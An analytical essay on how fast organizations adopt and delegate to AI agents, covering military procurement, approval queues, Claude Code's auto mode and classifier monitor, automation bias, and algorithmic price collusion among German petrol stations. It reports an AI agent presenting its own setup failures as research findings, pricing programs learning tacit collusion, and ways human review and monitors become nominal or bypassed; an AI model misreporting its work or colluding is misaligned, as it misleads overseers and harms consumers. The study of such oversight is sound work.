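Maven moved faster than the rest. Michael said that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had changed over "months ago", and that its users had already tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them. Carroll's account of authorization suggests a reason. A platform that has already passed review can supply more than 80% of the security controls that an application built for it needs, so a new model on that platform needs much less further review. The change at Maven is also the closest recorded case to a large model update, and it suggests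 that update lag on an established platform can be much shorter than the entry lag that came before it.

### Civilian agencies and China

American civilian agencies follow the same security law as the armed forces. They share a programme for unclassified cloud services, FedRAMP, which assesses a service once and publishes the result for hundreds of agencies to reuse. This is meant to save each agency most of the work, but the first authorization needs a sponsor. According to Carroll, agencies told GAO that they wanted new cloud services but wouldn't take on a sponsor's costs, which include hiring extra staff. FedRAMP names hiring and keeping enough staff as its greatest risk.

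A civilian agency, such as one that issues export licences, can therefore wait a long time for an AI system even though the system doesn't need the testing that a weapon does. But shared authorization saves more time with each agency that joins, so the first may wait a year for a service that the tenth can start using within weeks.

Much less is known about China, which has no counterpart to GAO's annual figures, so foreign researchers study the procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than state-owned arms makers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned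 arms makers were prominent among the winners, alongside many newer private firms and civilian universities. The two counts come from different searches, so comparing them doesn't show how fast Chinese purchases grew.

These studies show that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of suppliers, but they reveal little about its adoption lag. A notice gives the date of an award, but not how long the unit had waited for the money, when the software passed its security review, or whether anyone ever connected it to a live network. The delay after an award can be long. In the United States, the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI was announced in June 2025, 14 months before most of its staff could log in to ChatGPT. The PLA's most sensitive purchases probably never appear in notices at all.

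Organizational delay protects both sides only if it slows them both, and nobody outside the Chinese government can tell whether the PLA's authorizations take weeks or years. Hegseth's memo nevertheless treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". If the PLA is slower than the Pentagon, the 30-day rule will widen the existing US advantage and give Chinese planners, who can read the memo, a reason to cut their own reviews.

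## Once an AI system is in place, do people still set its pace?

Most of the delays described so far occur before an organization's AI system does anything. Suppose Harrow's entry lag is a year and Teller's is eighteen months. For a year neither firm can use an agent against the other, and for the next six months only Harrow can. After that, approval lag is the only one of these delays that still limits the pace of the contest. A long update lag may leave Teller with a weaker agent, but even a weak agent can place an order as soon as it has permission.

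### Steps of delegation

Organizations shorten approval lag by delegating. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, describe an earlier scale with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Programmers who tried the scale in a pilot study found it hard to interpret. For a contest between firms, four coarser steps are enough:

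1. People approve each action. A buyer at Harrow reads every quote request, e-mail and order before it goes out.
2. People approve exceptions. The agent sends routine orders itself and holds only those that break a rule, such as an order with an exclusivity clause.
3. People grant a standing delegation within a budget. The agent can spend $50,000 a week on pump housings as it likes, and a manager looks at the total on Friday.
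4. Agents direct other agents. One agent splits up the job of securing next year's housings and assigns the parts to others, which find suppliers, negotiate and order.

Programmers already use AI agents without starting each task themselves. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an orchestrator that turns a backlog or a schedule into continuous work for other agents, while people step in only when something fails.

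The fourth step can leave a firm's approval rules formally intact. The ordering agent may still have to request permission, but the request goes to the agent above it, which replies within seconds. An auditor checking for approvals would find one for every order.

### How many moves a day?

A simple model shows how much delegation speeds things up. Let m be the time the machine needs for a move, a the wait when a person has to approve it, and p the share of moves that need approval. If the agent makes one move at a time and stops while it waits, then on average

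time per move = m + p × a.

Suppose Harrow's agent takes one minute per move and approval takes four hours, or 240 minutes, day or night.

| Share of moves needing approval | Average time per move | Moves per day |
|---|---|---|
| All (p = 1) | 241 minutes | 6 |
| One in ten (p = 0.1) | 25 minutes | 58 |
| One in a hundred (p = 0.01) | 3.4 minutes | 424 |
| None (p = 0) | 1 minute | 1,440 |

If Harrow reviews one move in a hundred and Teller still approves everything, Harrow makes about 71 moves for each of Teller's.

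A faster model would hardly help Teller. If its agent needed one second per move instead of a minute, Teller would still make six moves a day, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for approval. The same upgrade would take Harrow from 424 moves a day to almost 600. Getting approvers to respond in half the time would double Teller's moves to twelve a day, and exempting nine moves in ten from approval would raise them to 58.

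People account for most of the elapsed time until p, the share of moves they review, falls below m/a, which here is 1 in 240, or about 0.4%. Harrow is still above that threshold when it reviews one move in a hundred, so in a sense its staff still set the average pace. But a typical run would be 99 moves in an hour and forty minutes, followed by a four-hour pause for review. If those 99 moves are enough to do the damage, the review comes too late to prevent it.

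### Do people still review the moves that matter?

Counting moves may exaggerate Harrow's lead, because the few moves that still need a signature may be the important ones. Harrow's agent could request quotes and compare foundries all day without hurting anyone, but would have to wait four hours for the director to sign the contract that cuts Teller off.

Suppose an attack takes 100 moves and Harrow reviews only the last. Harrow needs 100 minutes of machine time plus 240 minutes of waiting for the review, or less than six hours. Teller has to approve every move, so it needs almost 17 days. If both firms have finished their preparation and only the final contract remains, each needs 241 minutes. Harrow can therefore be anywhere from equally fast to about 71 times as fast as Teller, depending on how many of the moves look harmless.

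Reviewing only the consequential moves seems feasible in principle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by customers' agents through its public interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. In the model, an organization that reviewed only those actions could still make nearly 500 moves a day. The share would be higher for a purchasing agent, since its job is to place orders. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see everything that happened after them.

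Some evidence suggests that people examine larger decisions more closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. A firm might therefore lose little by requiring approval for plans but not for single actions. But an AI system can take a thousand actions over several days under one approved plan, and a rival may respond during that time in a way the plan doesn't cover.

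### The reviewer's queue

The model treats the four-hour wait as fixed, but the wait depends on how many requests are in front of the reviewer. Suppose one person at Harrow clears an average of ten requests an hour, that requests arrive at random, and that some take longer to check than others. In the standard queueing model for this case, the mean delay from a request's arrival to the decision is

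1 / (μ − λ) hours,

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With eight arrivals an hour the mean delay is 30 minutes. With 9.5 it is two hours, so a rise of less than a fifth in volume has quadrupled the delay. With 9.9 it is ten hours, and with ten or more the backlog never stops growing.

A few agents are enough to reach that point. An agent that makes a move every minute, needs approval for one in ten and keeps doing other work while it waits will send six requests an hour. Two such agents send twelve, more than the reviewer can ever clear. If Harrow ran ten agents and wanted to keep the reviewer at eight requests an hour, it would have to exempt almost 99% of their moves from review.

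A manager facing a two-hour queue can shorten it in several ways. Hiring a second reviewer would cut the mean delay to about eight minutes without reducing scrutiny, but it would add a salary. If the existing reviewer spent four minutes on each request instead of six, the delay would fall to eleven minutes. If the manager exempted the smallest fifth of the orders from review, it would fall to 25 minutes. These last two options reduce scrutiny but add nothing to the budget. Competition adds to the pressure to shorten the queue, but a monopolist would have the queue too.

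Programmers already seem to have trouble keeping up with coding agents. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produce. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that it changed its settings because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks altogether.

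### How often people let agents act alone

The best measurements of delegation come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026, the default setting required a person to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

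Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The two styles affect tempo very differently, because an agent that needs approval has to wait when its user is away, while a monitored agent can keep working.

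The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause and that existing ones could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This gap is a capability overhang inside organizations that have already adopted the technology.

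In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, starting August 14. In this mode, a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. A person has to approve actions again only if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps. Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company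 works this way.

Within a year of these measurements starting, a very widely used agent went from needing approval for each action to needing it only for exceptions. The supplier made the change for users who had never touched their settings. Large corporate customers got more time because their administrators could review auto mode first, and those administrators can still turn it off.

All this evidence is about programmers, who have unusually good reasons to delegate. Tests quickly show whether code works, and a programmer can usually restore the previous version. Software work made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's public sample, and no comparable figures exist for purchasing or military agents. About 73% of the actions in the sample still appeared to have a human involved in some way, although that can mean much less than approval. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks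 and 67% on the hardest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which would also apply to a long campaign against a rival.

### Approval without scrutiny

Even where people still approve each action, they may not be deciding anything. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that proves little by itself because most of the requests are probably harmless. In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

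The testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than people guarding their own systems. Anthropic also had a product to promote. The decline over the session is harder to explain by low stakes, however, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

The survey by Wu and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it relies on what people reported about their own work. The researchers asked programmers how often they approved seven kinds of action without looking closely. 64% said they often did so for at least one kind, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. This was least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most common for using the internet or other outside services (36%), which is also how an agent would reach a rival.

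Several of the survey's other results suggest that people don't save their attention for dangerous cases. Programmers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than others did. Those who knew of security incidents involving agents were also less careful, at 70% compared with 43%, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The gap remained, though, after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Programmers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more without looking, and they didn't compensate with other safeguards.

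How much autonomy an agent got also depended far more on the programmer than on the type of work. Differences between programmers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2%. If purchasing departments are similar, the speed of Harrow's agent may depend on which buyer is on shift.

Psychologists call the underlying habit *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives armed forces a false sense of security. Human intervention can also make things worse. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more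 likely. Still, Kahn thinks armed forces could manage automation bias better than companies, since they can train and test their people far more strictly. Her essay doesn't measure these effects, however, and nobody has published approval rates for a military targeting system.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, places the problem earlier, when the decision is being prepared. Chinese emperors had the final say but could not read every report, so the officials who sorted and drafted documents gained much of the real power. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. An AI system that finds the documents, ranks them and drafts the recommendation holds a similar position. Harrow's director sees a tidy page recommending the exclusive contract. Finding out which other foundries the agent rejected, and why, would take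 a day, so the director signs. Niu's statistical evidence concerns how often AI failures become public in different countries, so it doesn't directly test this account of why people sign.

Approving orders without judgment removes the chance that Harrow refuses, but it can still slow a conflict. If the director signs everything unread at five o'clock, an order that arrives at nine in the morning waits eight hours, and Teller has that time to find out about it. However, careless approval weakens the case for keeping the delay. In the experiment, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands without making anyone wait, while the testers blocked 13.6%. A manager who saw those figures would have good safety reasons to stop asking people for approval.

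Replacing the person with a classifier may therefore make an agent safer for its owner, while everyone else faces an agent that acts faster. The classifier protects Harrow from its own agent's mistakes, but it protects Teller much less, because if it blocks an action Harrow wants, an employee can leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### Petrol stations

Retailers adopted price-setting software slowly, but once in place, these systems interacted quickly. In 2015, more than a third of sellers in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing. By 2018, the average product's price reportedly changed every ten minutes, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

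Petrol stations took longer to adopt AI. A Danish fuel company bought AI pricing software in 2011, but such software became widely available in Germany only in 2017. Even after a brand signed a contract with a supplier, each station's owner had to decide whether to use the software, and might need faster internet and new payment terminals costing thousands of euros. A draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) compares this with electronic payment in Canada, which fewer than half of the leading brands' stations had adopted after ten years.

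Once the software was running, people mostly left it alone. One supplier reported that 80–90% of station owners never changed the default settings. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the research team, write that suppliers also say a large majority of users let the software set prices without human intervention. In the tempo model's terms, p was close to zero. German law also made rivals' prices easy to watch, since every station had to report a new price within a minute and websites published it at once.

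Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from minute-by-minute prices for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They looked for weeks in which a station's behaviour suddenly changed, for example because it began to adjust its price more often or to respond faster to a competitor. If at least two such measures changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. In the later version of the study, about 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software arrived.

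Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because better managers might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for support from headquarters, which makes adoption cheaper for a station but shouldn't depend on how good its own manager is. Estimated this way, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale price, by about 15%.

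The increase in margins depended on whether local competitors had also adopted the software. The published version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found no increase for stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the programs were affecting one another.

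In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted. By then the stations were more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Adoption came in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so they cover only about half a year of the higher margins in most places.

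### How programs could learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had shown in simulations how this could happen. They let pricing programs compete in an artificial market, typically two at a time, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with an entry, Q, for every price it could charge in every situation it might face. The entry was its estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price, and after each round the program corrected it:

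new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with current profit. The program occasionally tried a random price.

The programs weren't told to cooperate and couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021) explain in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* that in one representative set of simulations, the programs captured about 80% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the old level, so the high prices weren't just a failure to learn how to compete.

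The pricing programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, because each round corrects only one entry in the table. If sellers changed prices every ten minutes, 200,000 rounds would take almost four years, compared with about 139 days at one change a minute. The programs began raising prices well before they had finished learning, but Calvano and colleagues say the time scale remains an open issue. The delay comes from the number of rounds, so removing people from each round also shortens the learning time by making rounds faster.

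Other programs behave differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) ran several kinds against each other for 250,000 rounds. Prices settled close to the competitive level unless both sellers used a type called UCB, in which case they ended up above it. Nobody outside the suppliers knows what kind of program the German stations ran, or whether competing stations had bought the same one. So although the German results are good evidence that automated sellers can weaken competition, they are weaker evidence that this happens in the way the simulations suggest.

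The German case harmed drivers rather than rival stations, so it was hardly a conflict between the owners, and the fast responses probably suppressed one. Suppose a station earns an extra €30 an hour by undercutting its neighbour, until the neighbour matches the cut and each loses €60 from the lower price. If the neighbour's manager takes five hours to notice, the cut brings in €150, which more than covers the loss. If software matches the cut in five minutes, it brings in only €2.50, and an owner who understands this won't try it.

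*Pricing with algorithms* (2022) adds that a seller who hands pricing to a program is committed to its strategy until someone changes the program, which happens much less often than price changes. A program set to retaliate can therefore be more believable than a manager's threat, since no one will reconsider before it acts. Harrow could use this to deter Teller from bidding for the foundry's output. But such deterrence requires a response that takes away the attacker's gain. A petrol station can do this by matching a rival's price within minutes, but if Teller's orders are deleted, it can't respond by getting the same housings back.

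## Will rivalry and better AI shorten the lag?

Teller couldn't get its housings back after an attack, so it has a reason to connect its own AI system before Harrow moves. Harrow can work this out too, so fear of coming second may shorten both firms' entry lag. But each also has a reason to wait, because next year's system will probably be cheaper and more reliable.

### Racing and waiting

Economists call this an *adoption-timing game*. Each firm chooses when to adopt a technology whose price is falling, and its profit depends partly on when its rival adopts. Suppose that Harrow and Teller can each install a purchasing agent now for $10 million, including the cost of early mistakes, or in a year for $4 million. A firm that has an agent for a year while its rival has none takes $8 million of business from the rival. The payoffs in millions of dollars, with Harrow's first, are:

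| | Teller installs now | Teller waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Harrow installs now** | −10, −10 | −2, −12 |
| **Harrow waits a year** | −12, −2 | −4, −4 |

A year's lead is worth $8 million and waiting saves only $6 million, so Harrow is $2 million better off installing now, whatever Teller does. The same is true of Teller, so both install now and lose $10 million each, although they would have lost only $4 million each if both had waited. If the price were about to fall to $1 million, waiting would save $9 million and both firms would wait.

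A lead is worth more the longer the rival needs to catch up. If Teller could install an agent within three months of seeing Harrow's, the lead would be worth only about $2 million, and Harrow would have no reason to hurry. Long entry lags can therefore encourage firms to start early, because a rival without a system stays exposed for longer.

In 1981 Jennifer Reinganum showed that two identical firms may adopt at different dates even when neither has anything to learn from the other. In her model each firm fixes its date in advance. One adopts early and earns more, while the other gains less from adopting second and so waits for a lower price. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole pointed out in 1985 that a firm may abandon its date if it sees a chance to adopt first.

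Suppose that only the first firm with an agent can win an exclusive contract worth $12 million. The agent costs $20 million in 2027 and gets $2 million cheaper each year until it reaches $4 million in 2035. If we ignore interest, a firm without rivals would buy in 2035 and make $8 million. But if Teller plans to buy in 2035, its rival Harrow can buy in 2034 and still make $6 million, so Teller would do better to buy in 2033, and so on. This stops at 2031, when the agent costs as much as the contract is worth. Rivalry brings adoption forward by four years and eliminates the profit, but it doesn't bring adoption forward to 2027, because even the winner would then lose $8 million.

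Fudenberg and Tirole also found cases in which both firms wait and adopt late together, because adopting early would gain too little before the other firm responded. So rivalry doesn't always shorten the lag. Its effect depends on how much there is to gain by adopting first, and a state that fears invasion may see almost no limit to that gain.

### Ukraine after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 gave Ukraine's armed forces an unusually strong reason to adopt weapons faster. Before the invasion, a new weapon could spend years in state trials. The government then exempted many wartime purchases from ordinary tendering and let drones into service after a much shorter check. Officials say approval times fell to weeks or a few months. In April 2023 the government opened Brave1, which gives developers grants and access to military testers. In 2025 it began to let brigades order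 drones directly from an online catalogue, which could cut delivery times from months to weeks or less.

Ukrainian forces used some software before the government formally approved it. Delta, a digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and informants, grew out of work by volunteers and soldiers in the 2010s. Units used it to find Russian columns in the first weeks of the invasion, but the government approved it for the armed forces only in February 2023, almost a year later. Measuring Ukraine's adoption lag from official dates would therefore overestimate it.

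Other delays remained after the reforms. By 2025 Ukrainian manufacturers could build far more drones than the state had money to order, and pilots still needed training. Russian jamming could make a design useless within months, so units soon needed newer models. Delays in updating drones came to matter at least as much as delays in first adopting them.

Procurement was fast, but people kept much of the decision to strike. On most AI-assisted drones in use by 2025, a pilot chose the target and software steered only the last stretch, where jamming often cut the radio link. Soldiers therefore first gave up control at the stage of flight where they often could not steer the drone themselves.

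Ukraine's experience shows that a state can remove most of its procurement delay within a year or two under a serious enough threat, but it's a poor guide to how much delay ordinary competition would remove. Much of the speed also came from the product, since a small drone, unlike a frigate, costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and a brigade can test it in a field.

### Accidents and who pays for them

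In the game between Harrow and Teller, the risk of accidents raises the expected cost of moving early. Suppose an agent installed now has a 10% chance of causing a $30 million accident, which another year of testing would prevent. Waiting then saves $9 million on average instead of $6 million. That is more than the lead is worth, so both firms wait.

Liability slows a race only if both sides expect to pay for their accidents. If Harrow had generous insurance, or could pass the damage on to its customers, it would install its agent now while Teller, still liable, waited. Teller would then lose $12 million, the worst payoff in the table.

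The American property company Zillow shows how a firm can retreat when the losses are its own. It used software to estimate what houses would sell for and bought thousands of them based on those estimates. In November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter, it closed its house-buying business and announced that it would cut about 25% of its staff. Its competitor Opendoor kept buying houses. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, when its system sent out a flood of unintended orders. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. Knight merged with a competitor the next year, while other firms kept trading at machine speed.

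These accidents removed a firm from the race without slowing the race much. Regulators can hold back a whole group of users at once. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, the American aviation authority grounded the model for 20 months from March 2019, whichever airline owned it. The authority could do this because everyone could see the crashes and every airline needed its permission to fly, but a firm needs no such permission to use an AI purchasing agent.

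Insurers can apply pressure before an accident. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose policy includes these clauses has to carry the risk itself or buy separate cover, and either way its finance department has a reason to ask what the agent is allowed to do. Nobody has published figures on how many deployments this has delayed. The clauses wouldn't help protect the foundry from deliberate damage by Harrow, since liability policies generally don't cover deliberate harm and Harrow wouldn't have been counting on insurance.

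### Testing less to field sooner

Armed forces, unlike firms, accept some accidents as part of the job. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, counts more than 5,000 American service members who died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in service. He denies that military AI was an arms race in the usual sense, because that term implies abnormally fast growth in military spending, and AI took up only about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. But he thinks the belief in a race can itself do damage, because both sides may cut their testing if each expects the other to field AI systems early.

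His best example predates AI. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Its managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous kind of airflow, which later caused a crash that killed 19. After another crash in December 2000, the aircraft didn't fly again for about 17 months. The 70 skipped tests would probably have taken less time than that. The accidents lengthened the aircraft's entry lag, but the Pentagon never gave it up.

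The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre concludes that a slow bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding". A programme can lose ten years over budgets and contracts and then skip tests to make up time. The average delay in military procurement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has used the time to make a system safe.

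Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that race pressure also changes what counts as safe enough. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods of risk analysis during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed, for example, that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Societies were to set such limits through their elected institutions, and engineers were to estimate whether a design met them.

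No comparable limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organizations have set their own tolerances instead, and have weakened the meaning of established terms such as "safety case", originally a structured argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use. A defence ministry could then complete every step on its list but learn less from each. Khlaaf and Myers West expect weaker checks to harm the country that uses them, since an enemy can exploit an unreliable system.

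The argument is about standards and includes no measurement of how many weeks weaker standards save. Secretary Hegseth's memo of January 2026, with its 30-day rule for new models, fits the pattern described the year before. Scharre mentions pressure in the other direction, because commanders want weapons that work and forces that obey them. But commanders learn that a system is unreliable mainly by testing it, so this pressure weakens if the ministry cuts testing.

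### AI that connects itself

Even without a race, better AI could shorten the lag by doing the work of installing AI. A capable agent can write the code that connects a purchasing system to an old database, fill in a security questionnaire and draft the tests. If other programs can't connect to the database, the agent can click through its on-screen forms as an employee would. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, can update customer records, fill in online forms, and install and test software by itself.

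OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This is fast progress, but installing a system takes many tasks in a row. If an installation had five steps and Astra had an independent 72.6% chance of completing each, it would complete all five without help about one time in five. A programmer who corrected the failures along the way would still save a lot of time.

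An agent that works through the screen would save Harrow's programmers time, but it may make the security review harder and slower. A purpose-built connector can be limited to reading stock levels, while an agent logged in as a buyer can open whatever the buyer can.

The invented timetable from the discussion of firms shows how much time faster programming could save. Harrow needed 19 weeks. The security review took six, with a four-week legal review alongside it, and negotiating the contract took three. Connecting the software took the last ten, during which the buyers did four weeks of training. If AI cuts the connection work from ten weeks to one, Harrow saves only six weeks, because the buyers still need four weeks of training. If AI also halves the security review to three weeks, Harrow saves only two more, because the legal review still takes four. Harrow still needs 11 weeks, and people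 spend nearly all of that time reading, negotiating or learning.

Surveys of firms don't yet record whether installation times have fallen. McKinsey found that about a third of organizations had built a tool with coding agents instead of buying one, which suggests that the programming has become cheaper but is little evidence about the reviews. In one case, at the Pentagon, months of security testing still came before the launch of ChatGPT, even though coding agents were very capable by 2026.

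### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested how well models can do its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of that standard on average. Epoch would have sent back the work on every task for revision if a person had submitted it.

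AI that installs and tests other AI could mistake its own setup errors for findings. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent testing its own connection to Harrow's stock database could similarly report that the foundry had no spare capacity when the query had timed out.

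In November, Hong (2026) reported a second round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a whole job unaided.

There are signs, though, that these results won't last. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects at a quality a paying client would accept than their predecessors did.

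The lag can also shorten before AI meets Epoch's standard, which is whether it can replace the employee. Harrow's installation speeds up as soon as checking the AI's work takes less time than doing it. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that takes judgment. Writing a connector is clearly defined work, but deciding whether the agent should see the payroll folder is closer to a judgment call, and few managers would let the agent decide its own access.

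### Is bureaucracy a coordination problem?

Much of what remains in Harrow's 11 weeks is bureaucracy, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to think AI could eventually take that over too. Economists have long asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. They have mostly answered that large organizations are hard to coordinate, because people can pass on only some of what they know and most would rather not work. Hadfield and Koh suggest that these obstacles come from people, not from organizations themselves. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk.

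They also discuss a model by Zhong that bears on the director's signature. Several agents or people handle a decision in turn, and each may correct an existing error or add a new one. The one with the highest ratio of the probability of correcting an error to the probability of introducing one should go last. Suppose Harrow's director catches 60% of errors and introduces one in 2% of cases, a ratio of 30. An AI system catches 80% but introduces one in 5% of cases, a ratio of 16, so the director should sign last. If a better system still catches 80% but introduces an error in only 1% of cases, its ratio is 80 and it should go last instead. Hadfield and Koh expect people to make the final decisions at present but don't consider this inevitable.

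Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, reject the picture of bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out orders from the top. They argue that organizations are frustrating largely because they have to serve goals that nobody can measure on one scale. Harrow's sales staff want full shelves, its finance department wants to keep cash, and its lawyers want to stay out of court. An AI system has no objective way to weigh these goals against each other. Adding one to a bureaucracy will fix some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

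They also expect new disputes. Every large organization relies on simplified summaries of the world, and a summary can favour one side. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners then mixed in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a better grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers found it hard to explain what was wrong with such a technical-looking system. AI summaries may be even harder to contest. Officials could also phrase questions to get the answer they want from the AI, and two departments could arrive at a meeting with opposite recommendations from the same model.

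Farrell and Shalizi argue persuasively that AI won't settle such conflicts, but leaders can override them. The essay's main example is DOGE, the project led by Elon Musk that cut deeply into the American federal administration and tried to use AI for much of the work, often very badly. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell traces part of its appeal to the belief that officials exist to carry out the leader's programme. People who believe that will see a department's objections as mere delay. They may remove the department before AI can do the department's work, and the organization then acts faster but makes worse decisions.

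The two positions are also less opposed than they look, because a firm can settle a conflict between goals once and apply the result many times. Suppose Harrow's board argues for a month and decides that a late delivery is as bad as $50,000 in extra stock. The agent can then apply that figure to a thousand orders without asking anyone. The politics that Farrell and Shalizi describe would delay the policy but not the individual orders. The board would have to argue again about anything the figure doesn't cover, such as a chance to ruin Teller, but it could do so only if the agent recognized the case as different.

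### What can shrink, and who can shrink it

Most steps in adoption mix technical work, which better AI can speed up, with a decision that somebody has to make or accept.

| Step | What better AI can shorten | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | Writing and repairing connectors | Someone grants access |
| Security review | Gathering evidence, filling in forms, running tests | Someone accepts the risk |
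| Contract | Drafting and comparing terms | Both sides agree who pays for errors |
| Trial | Simulating cases | People come to trust the results |
| Approving an action | Summarizing the proposal | Someone answers for the outcome |

The delays in the right-hand column, which rest on law and responsibility, could shrink too, but through rivalry rather than technical progress. The law usually specifies who must decide, but seldom how long they must take. American security law requires a government official to accept the risk of a system, but an official who trusted the AI-written evidence, or feared a rival enough, could do so in an hour. Ukraine's government shortened its weapon trials without needing better technology.

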